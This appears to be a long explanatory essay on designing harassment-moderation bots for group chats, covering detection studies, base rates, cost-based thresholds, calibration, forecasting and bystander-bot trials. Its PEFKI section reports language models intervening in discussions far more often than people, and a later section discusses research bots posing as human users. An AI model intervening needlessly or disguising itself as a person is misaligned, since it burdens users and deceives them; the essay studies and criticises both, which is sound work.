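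The count should leave out people defending Nora, even if they swear. It also doesn't distinguish cruelty from deserved criticism. A moderator who makes an unpopular decision may get fourteen annoyed replies, most of them fair. So the count is better suited to calling in a human than to punishing anyone, and the alert should name Nora as someone who may need help instead of listing fourteen offenders.

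### A test on teenagers' private messages

The fullest recent test of this kind of procedure used private chats, where it is usually clearer who is talking to whom. Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) collected 80,053 Instagram messages from 26 volunteers aged 12 to 18, some of whom had risk factors for suicide, for *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*. Pairs of annotators labelled 14,604 of the messages, reading the ten messages before each one, and a third annotator settled disagreements.

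The annotators gave the same label 97.2% of the time, but only because nearly every message was harmless. Their kappa was 0.11, so they agreed little about which messages were harassment. The researchers then excluded the messages that the volunteers had sent themselves and three used as examples in the prompts. This left 7,525 messages, of which 40 were harassment.

A language model, Llama 4 Scout, judged each message with the 50 before it. If it answered "harassment", a second prompt asked it to reconsider more cautiously. This second look cut the false positives from 156 to 109. The researchers compared the result with toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, and with a majority vote of 30 classifiers trained on public posts:

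| | Harassment found (of 40) | Innocent messages flagged (of 7,485) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, two prompts, with context | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| toxic-bert, single messages | 13 | 135 | 9% |
| Vote of 30 classifiers | 16 | 82 | 16% |

Llama found the most harassment, but more than four in five of its flags were wrong. It flagged only 1.5% of the messages that weren't harassment, but these far outnumbered the messages that were, which made up about 0.5% of the total. The results may also overstate performance, because the researchers refined their prompts using the same labelled messages they tested on.

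Lu and colleagues conclude that conversational context is critical. Their annotators found many messages impossible to judge alone, but their comparison of models doesn't measure how much context helped Llama, because Llama never judged the messages without it. Llama could have outperformed toxic-bert partly or entirely because it is a larger and newer model. Toxic-bert did better on single messages than on whole conversations. Shen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because each model judged the same lines with and without context.

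The prompts also show how hard it is to describe the difference between banter and harassment. One instruction was that passive-aggressive messages are not harassment, which would clear message 9. Another was that apparently harmful words aimed at someone are definitely harassment, which would flag Omar's joke at message 2. Most of the cases Llama missed were indirect, such as a remark that all of some girl's pictures were hideous.

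### Tests with more than two people

Harassment is probably harder to judge in group chats than in two-person chats. In *SDARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models recognise and respond to stigmatising remarks, models did worse in group dialogue than in two-person exchanges on nearly every measure. When the researchers replaced the target and the defender with more people who shared the prejudice, the models reproduced it more often. Stigma is not the same as harassment, and a bot that only outputs labels may be less affected than an assistant that joins the conversation. Still, owners should test how the moderator handles a pile-on in which nobody defends the target.

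Real bullying chats often involve children, and researchers can rarely get access to them, so many use invented chats as test material instead. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared chats that teenagers had role-played as a victim, bullies and supporters of each side with chats written by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3. The models broadly reproduced who took part and who held power over whom, but they distorted the timing of the exchanges and how much aggression came from each role. GPT tended to tone down the abuse, Grok exaggerated it, and Llama came closest overall but blurred the differences between roles.

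A bot that performs well on chats written by Grok may therefore miss the subtler harassment in real groups. The role-played chats were also staged, so moderators' past cases are still a better test of how well a bot will work on their server.

### A fast filter in front of a slow model

Running all five steps on every message takes time and money. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) reports that small classifiers took less than 10 milliseconds per message, while calls to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took 700 to 1,100 milliseconds. In the 2026 talk, Pereira said DoorDash's calls to language models took 2 to 10 seconds on average. Even with Phi-4, a fairly small model, Fuchs and colleagues needed about 306 hours on four graphics processors to label 20.2 million messages. That is roughly 18 messages a second, less than a tenth of the message rate in the popular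 Twitch channels that Han and colleagues sampled.

The usual design has two stages, like OpenAI's. DoorDash's first filter was a free moderation service, which cleared about 90% of messages. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million examples, enough to train a small model of its own. Pereira wrote in 2025 that this model handled 99.8% of messages on its own, usually in under 300 milliseconds, and that the rest could take up to three seconds. In the later talk, the share sent on to the language model was "less than 10%", which could be far more than the 0.2% left over in the 2025 figure.

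Sending only some messages to a language model saves a lot of money. DoorDash's users send more than 4 million chat messages a day. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per call, checking them all would cost about $4,000 a day, checking 10% would cost $400, and checking 0.2% would cost $8. Including context makes each call more expensive, because a model that receives 50 earlier messages with each new one has roughly fifty times as much chat to process. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, found that mid-sized models could handle most routine cases, while GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored near the top but may be too slow and expensive for live use.

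DoorDash counted about half as many incidents of verbal abuse after it introduced the system. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The task was also easier than moderating a group chat, because a customer and a courier are usually strangers who deal with each other for less than an hour. The system therefore rarely has to recognise a shared joke or work out who "you" refers to.

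Even there, the filter caused misses that the language model could not correct. Pereira explained that this first stage cleared some abuse containing abbreviations. DoorDash had to find more examples and retrain the filter, which by then was in its ninth version.

The owner can catch more cases like message 9 by letting events as well as words trigger the second stage. For example, after Kit asks the others to stop, every message addressed to him in the next half hour could go straight to the language model. The same could happen when several people start replying to one member. A small server may not need a filter, since having the model check all 2,000 messages a day would cost $2 at the invented price, plus the cost of context.

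Delay matters less if the bot lets messages appear and checks them afterwards. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model this way, so users don't have to wait and the company can still step in. But in a group chat, the target may read the abuse before the bot removes it. This risk is easier to accept on a quiet Discord server than on Twitch.

### Voice chat

Pereira notes that by the time DoorDash's system has transcribed and analysed a sentence in a live voice call, the other person has already heard it. The system can then end the call and prevent further contact between the two people. DoorDash has more than 400,000 calls a day, and at first the system only flagged calls for staff, who reviewed them and adjusted the thresholds. DoorDash let the system act automatically once the flags were reliable.

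A group voice channel adds the problem of several people talking at once. The bot has to work out who spoke before it can work out whom they meant, and a mistake could silence the wrong person. If the bot can identify the speaker, muting them is usually better than ending the call, which would also cut the target off from their friends. To use such a bot, the channel's owner has to let software listen to every conversation, including the many without harassment, and should tell members this before they join.

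## Deciding whether and when to act

Once the bot has scored a message, it has to decide whether to do anything, and the rarity of harassment makes that hard. Suppose a large Discord server gets 10,000 messages a day and 50 of them are harassment, a base rate of 0.5%. The bot has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. With these invented numbers, one day looks like this:

| | Harassment | Innocent | All |
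|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |

Of the 244 messages the moderator flags each day, 45 are harassment, a precision of 18%. Precision is this low because innocent messages are about 200 times as common as harassing ones. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the moderator could wrongly flag only five messages a day, or about one in every 2,000 innocent messages.

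Half a percent is a realistic figure. Lu and colleagues found roughly that share of harassment in teenagers' private messages. Hate speech was rarer on Twitter. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. They tested several classifiers, including Perspective, and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Many of the false positives were crude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group. A harassment bot might be right to flag some of those, since an insult can be harassment without mentioning a group.

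The classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at labeling them as hateful or not. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. A moderator who read only that top 3.2% would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using scores to direct human review. But 3.2% of the invented server's messages is 320 a day, far too many for a few volunteers to read.

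The base rate also changes within a day. In the half hour after Kit asks his friends to stop, perhaps one message in five is harassment. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would rise from 18% to 92%. The bot would probably make more mistakes during an argument, because innocent messages sound angrier. Even if it wrongly flagged 10% of innocent messages, its precision would be 69%.

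### Choosing the action with the best average result

A flag that is probably wrong can still justify a mild response. Let p be the probability that a message is harassment, B the harm that an action averts if it is, and C the harm that the action does if it isn't. On average, the action averts pB and causes (1 − p)C, so it is worth taking when:

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C. The threshold is therefore C/(B + C). Here is the rule with invented values:

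| Action | B | C | Worth taking above | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 11p − 1 |
| Removal | 20 | 10 | 0.33 | 30p − 10 |
| Ban | 30 | 120 | 0.80 | 150p − 120 |

The bot should take the action with the largest average gain, which may not be the most severe one that passes its threshold. At a probability of 0.4, removal passes its threshold with a gain of 2, but a private warning has a gain of 3.4. Their gains are equal when 11p − 1 = 30p − 10, at about 0.47, and the gains from removal and a ban are equal at about 0.92. The bot should therefore stay silent below 0.09, send a warning from 0.09 to 0.47, remove the message from 0.47 to 0.92, and ban the sender above 0.92.

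If the only information about the 244 messages is that the bot flagged them, each has an 18% chance of being harassment. Warning all the senders would produce a net gain of 251 units. Removing all the messages would produce a net loss of 1,090, and banning all the senders a net loss of 22,530.

On Kit's server, the bot has more to go on:

| Message | Probability (invented) | Best action |
|---|---|---|
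| 2: Omar's first joke | 0.03 | Silence |
| 6: the same words after Kit's request | 0.40 | Private warning |
| 8: a third person joins in | 0.75 | Removal |
| 10: Kit swears back | 0.05 | Silence |

The same calculation applies to escalation. Suppose escalating a message takes human moderator time worth 3 units, and the moderator removes harassment and leaves innocent messages alone. The average gain is then 20p − 3, which is higher than for the other options when p is between about 0.22 and 0.70. If half the benefit of removal is lost before the moderator acts, the gain drops to 10p − 3, and a private warning is better than escalation at every value of p.

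Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a system that makes this kind of choice. They trained a second model to predict when a language model's verdict was wrong, then weighed the cost of an error against the cost of a human review. Their method gave better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty. Most of the team work for a company, Zefr, and they estimated the cost of an error from the business that undetected errors would lose. A server owner shouldn't copy those values, because they leave out most of the harm an error does to Kit or Omar.

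The language model's two kinds of "inconclusive" answer would suit a small server, though. It can give one when it lacks evidence and the other when the policy doesn't cover the case. If the bot can't tell who "loser" refers to, a moderator should look at the conversation. If the rules don't say whether members may mock someone who has left the server, the owner should change the rules.

### Who sets the values

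The thresholds depend heavily on B and C, and people can reasonably disagree about both. An owner who thinks bans are easy to reverse might set C, the harm of a mistaken ban, at 30 instead of 120. The bot would then ban people above 0.67 instead of 0.92, even though its accuracy hadn't changed. Someone who left another server because of harassment might want a high B, and someone who wrongly lost an account might want a high C.

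An owner can also use a threshold to work out how much harm it assumes a mistaken ban does. The Claude-based bot described earlier lets an owner ban people for messages that score 0.7. That score is the break-even point if a mistaken ban does about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. An owner who thinks a mistaken ban does more harm than that should raise the threshold or take away the bot's power to ban.

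A deeper objection is that the rule adds together harms to different people. Kit benefits when the bot removes a cruel message, but Omar suffers when it removes a joke. Some people would say that nobody should lose their place in a community because of a probability, even if the average result is good. That is a good reason to leave bans to human moderators, whatever the score.

The values also change over time. The tenth mistaken warning annoys a person more than the first, and B is close to zero if the sender ignores warnings. A single threshold can cause more mistakes for some groups than for others.

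### Calibrated scores

The rule works only if p is the actual probability that a message is harassment. When p is 0.95, a ban has an average gain of 22.5. But if only 60% of the messages with that score are harassment, the ban has an average loss of 30. The bot therefore needs calibrated scores, which Perspective didn't provide.

Language models are often too confident. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six open general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety tests, and all six were overconfident. Hu reduced the problem with a method called temperature scaling, which works in three steps:

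1. Convert the score to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. Divide the result by a fixed number, the temperature.
3. Convert it back to a probability.

The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, depending on the model. The lowest reduces a score of 0.99 to about 0.85, and the highest reduces it to about 0.62. Neither score would justify a ban under the invented values. The method made calibration error 2.8 to 6 times smaller. It keeps messages in the same order, and it doesn't change any verdicts because scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5.

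Many chat bots prompt a model to output a score. In Hu's tests, the confidence scores that models output on a scale of 1 to 10 were better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. But the probabilities were better for picking out likely mistakes for human review.

Guard models, trained specifically to label text as safe or harmful, were better calibrated on average than general models in Hu's comparison. Their confidence scores can still be badly misleading. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a rival guard model, found that Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers but made far more errors with over 90% confidence than the new model did.

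Calibration on a public test may not carry over to a group chat. Half of Hu's test items were harmful. On such a test, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. On a server where harassment makes up 0.5% of messages, the same evidence gives only about a 4% probability of harassment, if the messages are otherwise similar. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

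An owner therefore has to calibrate the bot on the server's own messages. Moderators could label 50 messages that scored around 0.9, without seeing the scores. If they judge 30 to be harassment, the owner should treat a score of 0.9 as a 60% chance of harassment. With so few messages, the true figure could be from about 46% to 74%, but the bot would remove the message across nearly all of that range.

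Calibration can't make up for a model making the wrong kind of mistake. Hu found that Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Of the general models in the study, GPT-4.1 mini raised the fewest false alarms, flagging 5.7% of harmless items and missing about 25% of harmful ones. That still isn't good enough for a quiet server by Hu's formula, which weighs the two errors by the base rate and by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.5%, the model would do better than a bot that never flags anything only if a miss were more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. For the private warning above, a miss is 10 times as bad. The model would probably do better in a real chat, since some harmless test items were chosen to mislead models.

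### Acting too early or too late

The rule determines what the bot should do with the evidence it has now, but the next message may make the case clearer. If the bot waits a few seconds and Kit answers message 6 with a laughing face, the delay may have prevented a needless intervention. But if Jess joins in while the bot is waiting, Kit has to read another insult.

A simple version of the choice assumes that the next message will settle the matter. Waiting avoids the average harm of a mistaken intervention, (1 − p)C, but the target suffers some extra harm, d, if the message is harassment. Waiting is therefore better when pd is less than (1 − p)C. For removal, where C is 10, the bot should wait at a probability of 0.5 if the delay does less than 10 units of harm, and at 0.9 only if it does less than about 1.1. These limits are usually too high because the next message rarely settles everything.

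The harm of delay varies a lot. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm of leaving a post unreviewed as proportional to the views it gets, which no one knows in advance. That makes sense for public posts, but in a small chat the most important view is the target's. The bot can wait for a moderator if the target, Kit, has gone to bed, but it has almost no time if he is streaming on Twitch and reading the chat aloud.

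Acting early also has drawbacks. If a bot interrupts an argument about racing rules, members may start arguing about the bot instead. Members who get pointless warnings also learn to ignore useful ones.

### Forecasting which conversations will turn hostile

Some researchers have tried to give moderators more time by predicting personal attacks. In a task called Conversations Gone Awry, a model reads a conversation one comment at a time and estimates the probability that it will end in an attack. It raises an alert when the estimate passes a threshold, and the alert counts as correct only if it comes before the attack. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) explains that ordinary toxicity detection labels abuse that has already happened.

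The first collection for this task, from 2018, contained conversations between Wikipedia editors. A later one came from Change My View, a Reddit debating forum, and counted a conversation as derailed if moderators had removed its last comment for rudeness or hostility. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) expanded that collection to 19,578 conversations and compared 13 models. CRAFT, a model from 2019, was right 63% of the time and raised false alarms in 56% of the conversations that stayed civil. The best model, Gemma 2 9B, was right 71% of the time and raised false alarms in 34% of the civil ones. Its correct alerts came about four comments before the attack.

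Half of the test conversations derailed. If only 20 of every 1,000 conversations on a real server ended in an attack, Gemma would warn of about 15 of them and raise about 335 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 4%.

People are better than models at recognising when an argument will calm down. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read conversations from the same forum one comment at a time and decided after each whether to raise an alert. After some practice, they were about as accurate as the best model. They raised false alarms in 16% of civil conversations, compared with the model's 36% on the same sample, but they missed more attacks.

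The model's estimate of tension was lower, on average, when the volunteers raised alerts than when the model did, so the volunteers weren't simply waiting for things to get worse. They differed from the model in which tense moments they let pass. The estimated tension fell with the next comment after 61% of the model's alerts, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alerts.

Kim and colleagues turned this into a procedure. When the estimated risk passes the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and the forecaster estimates the risk again after each one. If at least eight of the ten bring the risk back below the threshold, the system waits for the real reply. This reduced the false-positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7%. Accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but recall fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Delaying alerts at random led to more false positives and lower accuracy, but slightly better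 recall.

The improvement would make only a small difference in a live chat. At the hypothetical rate of 20 attacks per 1,000 conversations, the better system would raise about 260 false alarms and 14 correct ones. Even if it did as well as the volunteers, only about 7% of its alerts would be correct.

*Toxicity Ahead* (2025) extends forecasting to discussions on GitHub, where programmers work on shared code, by having a language model first summarise how a conversation is developing. But *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* describes adapting forecasters to unfamiliar communities as heavily underexplored. For example, a model trained on debates between strangers will have had few training examples of friends insulting each other for fun.

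### The case against acting on a forecast

A forecast is about something nobody has done yet. If the bot warns Omar because an argument about heavy cars might turn nasty, he can fairly reply that he has broken no rule. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary interventions could disrupt legitimate disagreement or suppress minority views.

The forecast also applies to the conversation as a whole, so it doesn't identify who will attack. A bot that warned everyone involved could warn the future target. If the conversation then stayed calm, the owner couldn't tell whether the warning had helped or had never been needed.

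One argument for forecasting is that human moderators also pay closer attention when they sense trouble, and few members would object to that. A forecast can also go to the person writing. Tran and colleagues describe ConvoWizard, a tool that shows people how likely their conversation is to derail and whether their draft reply would make things worse, then lets them decide what to post. Tran and colleagues advise using forecasting tools alongside human supervision and telling users when forecasts affect them.

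A forecast with a precision of 4 to 7% falls below even the invented threshold for a private warning. It could still justify sending the next few messages to the slower language model or moving the conversation up a moderator's list, but the bot should wait for an actual message before it warns anyone.

### The PEFKI study

A language model that decides for itself when to speak may do so too often. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, July 2026) compared people's and models' decisions about when to facilitate a discussion. Facilitation means taking part in a discussion to improve it, for example by thanking someone, drawing out a quiet member or asking people to be civil, so it covers more than dealing with harassment.

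The researchers combined several collections of discussions into one called PEFKI, which includes Wikipedia disputes, Reddit threads, public consultations and transcripts of debates. They sampled 1,224 excerpts of six comments each. They recruited 11 people with experience of labelling text, trained them in facilitation tactics, and analysed the answers of the ten who finished. After the participants reported some excerpts as malformed, 721 remained.

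People and six open models rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on whether it called for encouraging good behaviour, discouraging bad behaviour, or not intervening. The models were the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 3.3 70B.

Most participants chose not to intervene in a large majority of excerpts. The models intervened far more often, usually with encouragement. In 36 excerpts, not one person agreed with the models' majority verdict:

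| Label in those 36 excerpts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 52% | 5% |
| Discourage | 23% | 30% |
| Both | 19% | 4% |
| No intervention | 6% | 61% |

Some of these excerpts contained little more than greetings or a host choosing who speaks next. Unnecessary praise in a chat is annoying but much less harmful than punishing an innocent person, so these results don't show that a harassment bot would ban too many people.

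The models' failures to detect hostility are more worrying. In one argument about gender roles and childcare, someone aimed a crude description of pregnancy at another person. All ten participants and both Llama models chose to discourage this. Three of the other models chose to encourage the discussion, and the fourth chose to do both. Tsirmpas and colleagues suggest that the models detected an exchange of arguments but missed the hostility.

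The researchers also tried five prompts, including two that warned against intervening too much, and the models gave broadly similar answers across them. The comparison measures only how often the answers matched, so it doesn't show how much the warnings reduced unnecessary interventions. Still, an owner shouldn't assume that adding "only step in when necessary" to a prompt will solve the problem.

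In a second test, models read a comment and up to three before it, then predicted whether a facilitator would speak next. The researchers compared the same six models with ModernBERT, a smaller classifier that they trained for the task. These are the results for two of the five collections:

| Model | Wikipedia disputes: precision / recall | Public consultations: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
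| ModernBERT | 41% / 72% | 32% / 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 35% / 96% | 25% / 99% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% / 47% | 15% / 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% / 84% | 25% / 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% / 43% | 15% / 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% / 39% | 18% / 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27% / 26% | 10% / 2% |

OLMo 2 7B predicted an intervention almost every time, while Qwen 2.5 32B hardly ever did in the consultations. The tendency to intervene too much therefore depends on the model, the material and the question. ModernBERT was more consistent, and Tsirmpas and colleagues consider it the more reliable option, but its F1 score for predicting interventions in the consultations was 0.39. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.40 by predicting an intervention in almost every case. The comparison is rough because ModernBERT had fewer test cases.

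Raising ModernBERT's threshold, the usual way to make a bot more cautious, barely improved its precision and quickly reduced its recall. A higher threshold helps only when the model gives its correct alerts higher scores than its false ones.

The study has several limitations as a guide to harassment bots. All six language models were at least a year old and fairly small by current standards, and the researchers ran compressed versions. The six-comment excerpts left out the history between members, which human facilitators normally know. The researchers also assumed that good facilitators should behave roughly as people do, although their own participants often disagreed with each other. The results are a good reason to test how often a model intervenes before letting it post in a chat, but they aren't enough to predict how today's strongest models would treat Kit and Omar.

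### Checking again before speaking

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that controls the timing of its interventions. The system used GPT-5 to help groups of three choose a job candidate in a text chat. It checked for new messages every ten seconds. GPT-5 then scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member and arguing for an alternative. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message for that intervention. If anyone had posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again.

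With this help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o spoke on a fixed schedule of every 90 seconds, and whenever a group addressed it. Participants didn't seem to mind much and shared more information, but their final decisions didn't significantly improve. Neither experiment involved harassment. They also used different models, tasks and kinds of help, so they don't show that flexible timing caused the better result.

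Córdova and colleagues chose the threshold of 70 using the scoring guide in their prompt and checked it in pilot conversations. An owner could set the threshold for a bot that moderates harassment in a similar way, but would still need calibrated probabilities to use the cost rule.

The final check for new messages would be useful on Kit's server. If Omar apologises while the bot is writing him a warning, sending it could restart an argument that has just ended. But a bot that started over after every new message would never act in a busy Twitch chat, and a crowd attacking one person could keep it silent by posting. The bot should reconsider only when a new message changes the situation, such as an apology from Omar or a laugh from Kit.

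## Replying in public as a bystander would

If Omar hasn't apologised by the time the bot has written its warning, the bot can send the warning to him alone or post it in the channel. A public reply works like a friend saying "leave him alone", because Kit and everyone else watching can read it. Psychologists have long studied why people often don't speak up like this, and researchers have tried having bots do it instead.

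### Why bystanders stay silent

In 1970 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described helping as a sequence of five steps. Someone who gets stuck at any of them does nothing. Suppose Kit's server has grown, and thirty members are online when Omar posts message 9, about the server being nicer without Kit:

| Step | What could stop a member | What a bot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | The chat is moving too fast | Read every message |
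| Interpret it as serious | Omar might be joking | Score the message, sometimes wrongly |
| Take responsibility | Somebody closer to Kit will surely speak up | Follow a duty that the owner has given it |
| Choose a response | Nothing comes to mind | Pick a prepared reply or write one |
| Act | Omar might turn on them next | Post at once |

Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, tried to automate all five steps. A bot is weakest at the second step because it often can't tell a joke from an attack. Unlike a friend's objection, a bot's reply also can't show Kit that someone in the group minds.

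The third step gets harder in a crowd. Latané and Darley pointed out that each bystander feels less responsible when more are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Costello, Hawdon and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Others Online*, list two other obstacles. People worry about how a large audience will judge them, and they may take everyone else's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

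*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a later meta-analysis, which found that the bystander effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to help. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* describes camera footage of public aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, in which at least one bystander intervened in just over 90% of incidents. Many of the other people present may still have stood by.

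Those findings may not extend to a chat. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports that other people's presence mattered less when a situation seemed dangerous or when helping carried a physical risk. Someone who defends Kit in a Discord server risks embarrassment or becoming the next target, but not physical harm, so the older account of bystanders staying silent in a crowd probably applies better there than in a street fight.

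### Could a bot make people less likely to help?

Members who assume that the bot will deal with Omar may not step in themselves. Costello and colleagues expected a similar effect from website administrators, based on Donald Black's theory that people settle grievances themselves more often when official control is weak. In 2018 they asked 958 Americans aged 18 to 26 how often they defended people under attack online or told attackers to stop.

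People who often saw administrators delete offensive comments were not significantly more or less likely to defend others. But people who often saw other users defend someone were more likely to do so themselves. The survey can't establish causation, because people who defend others may also notice other defenders more, or spend time in friendlier communities.

Direct evidence about bots is hard to find. Administrators usually delete messages out of sight, while a bot that replies in the channel visibly takes the defender's place. This could discourage members from speaking up or make them feel safer doing so. An owner could test this by switching off public replies in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how often members defend each other in weeks with and without those replies.

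### Munger's experiment on Twitter

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether a public rebuke changes what harassers do. Munger found white men on Twitter who had harassed other users with anti-black slurs, then rebuked them from accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people. Atlanta Black Star, a news outlet, describes the four kinds of account:

| | 500 to 550 followers | 10 followers |
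|---|---|---|
| White man ("Greg") | High status, same group | Low status, same group |
| Black man ("Rasheed") | High status, other group | Low status, other group |

Of the four kinds of account, the white one with many followers was the most effective, and the men who heard from it used significantly fewer slurs. This is probably because people care more about disapproval from a high-status member of their own group. The experiment tracked slurs, so the men may have stayed just as hostile in other words.

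The same method failed for misogynist slurs. So many people used them affectionately with friends that the real harassment was too hard to pick out by hand.

A moderation bot can't honestly copy the most effective version, because it has no race and isn't anyone's peer. A well-liked member telling Omar to stop would be closer to what Munger tested.

### The Reddit trial

Hemphill and colleagues ran a much larger test on Reddit between November 2019 and April 2020, and published it in June 2026. Their detector flagged a comment only if a classifier trained on 4,000 labelled comments classified it as an insult and a grammar rule matched an insulting word attached to "you".

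On 547 test comments, half of them insults, the classifier had a precision of 88% and a recall of 60%. If insults made up, say, 5% of comments, its precision would be about 28%. The grammar rule would presumably have removed some false positives, but the bot may still have scolded a fair number of people who hadn't insulted anyone.

The researchers first tried posting replies by hand. They saw enough accepted teasing and everyday hostility to conclude that bots would be unwelcome in communities about gaming, sports, mental health or men's rights, so they left those communities out of the trial. The trial therefore provides the least evidence about places like Kit's racing server.

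The detector identified 26,298 users who had posted insults, and the researchers randomly assigned 2,955 of them to receive a single public reply. The bot chose it at random from 35 replies in seven styles:

| Style | What the reply did | Users | Average insults in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | | 21,048 | 1.14 |
| Apologise | Said sorry for the argument, or on behalf of someone in it | 258 | 1.20 |
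| Appreciate | Praised the passion or the topic, but asked for civility | 269 | 1.24 |
| Avoid | Expressed disappointment or told others to move on | 447 | 1.24 |
| Compromise | Looked for a middle ground | 474 | 1.18 |
| Confront | Told people to stop fighting | 509 | 1.28 |
| Meme | Posted a joke image about respect or staying calm | 479 | 1.17 |
| Smooth | Offered sympathy | 272 | 1.25 |

The group that got no reply had the lowest average. Unlike the regressions, these raw averages aren't adjusted for how people behaved before the trial. The seven treated groups total 2,708 people, 247 fewer than the researchers assigned.

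A reply made no difference to whether someone insulted anyone in the following week. The odds ratio was 1.013, where 1 means the odds are the same with and without a reply.

For the number of insults, the effect depended on the person's record. Let x be the percentage of someone's comments in the previous month that were insults. According to the regression, a reply multiplied the expected number of insults by:

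1.064 × 0.987ˣ

For someone with no earlier insults, the regression predicts 6% more insults after a reply. It predicts no difference when the earlier insult rate is about 5%, and 18% fewer insults when it is 20%. The regression covers 9,229 people, apparently those who insulted someone again, so the comparison is less clean than the original random assignment.

According to the abstract, automated replies to insults "can effectively reduce their rate", but according to one of the paper's own headings, the bots had no impact on the rate. The regression for the share of comments that were insults showed no overall effect. Among frequent insulters, the share was slightly higher after a reply, by about 0.6 percentage points for someone who started at 20%. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that these people may have become less active without becoming less hostile.

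The abstract also names appreciation as the best style. But people who received an appreciative reply had 27% higher odds of insulting someone again, though the evidence for this was weak. Appreciation did better than no reply only among people who already insulted others fairly often. With seven styles and several outcomes, a few styles are likely to look effective by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't design the trial to test individual styles.

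Popularity was a poor guide too. Joke images earned the bot the most upvotes, but the people who received them posted more insults afterwards.

Reassuringly, replies in the trial didn't provoke a clear backlash. But the trial gives an owner little reason to expect that a bot's public reply would improve Omar's behavior, as he is a friend having a bad evening, not a habitual insulter. The researchers used the same detector to measure the results, so its mistakes may have hidden a small benefit. They also followed people for only a week and didn't measure whether the replies helped the targets.

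### Bots that pose as people

The Reddit accounts looked like those of ordinary users, with random usernames and a history of harmless comments that team members had posted by hand. The paper doesn't say that anyone ever learned the accounts were bots. Munger's accounts followed celebrities and news outlets and posted generic messages. In a later experiment, reported in *Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility on Twitter* (2017), Munger used bots that shared the political identity of the people they addressed.

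A researcher can argue that the disguise was necessary because people may react differently when they know they are talking to a bot. That possibility also limits what an owner can learn from these experiments. If the rebukes worked because they seemed to come from a person, a labelled bot might achieve less.

An owner shouldn't copy the disguise. When a member objects to message 9, Omar and Kit learn something true about what the group thinks. A bot posing as a member fakes that information. If Kit later found out that his only defender was a bot pretending to be a friend, he could reasonably feel worse than if nobody had spoken. Members would also have reason to doubt the next stranger who stood up for someone.

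The bot should therefore say that it is a bot, in its name or in the message, even if this makes the reply less effective.

### Language models as mediators

The Reddit bot posted one fixed sentence, but a language model could read the whole argument and try to calm it. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) tested this on 737 hostile Reddit threads in *From Moderation to Mediation*. Twelve models assessed each argument for unfair claims and moments of escalation, then wrote a message to the people in it.

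Another language model graded the results, using criteria that people had checked. Average scores ranged from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10, with a small open model lowest and two versions of Claude 4.5 highest. The range is so narrow that either mediation is an easy task or the grader could barely tell good mediation from bad.

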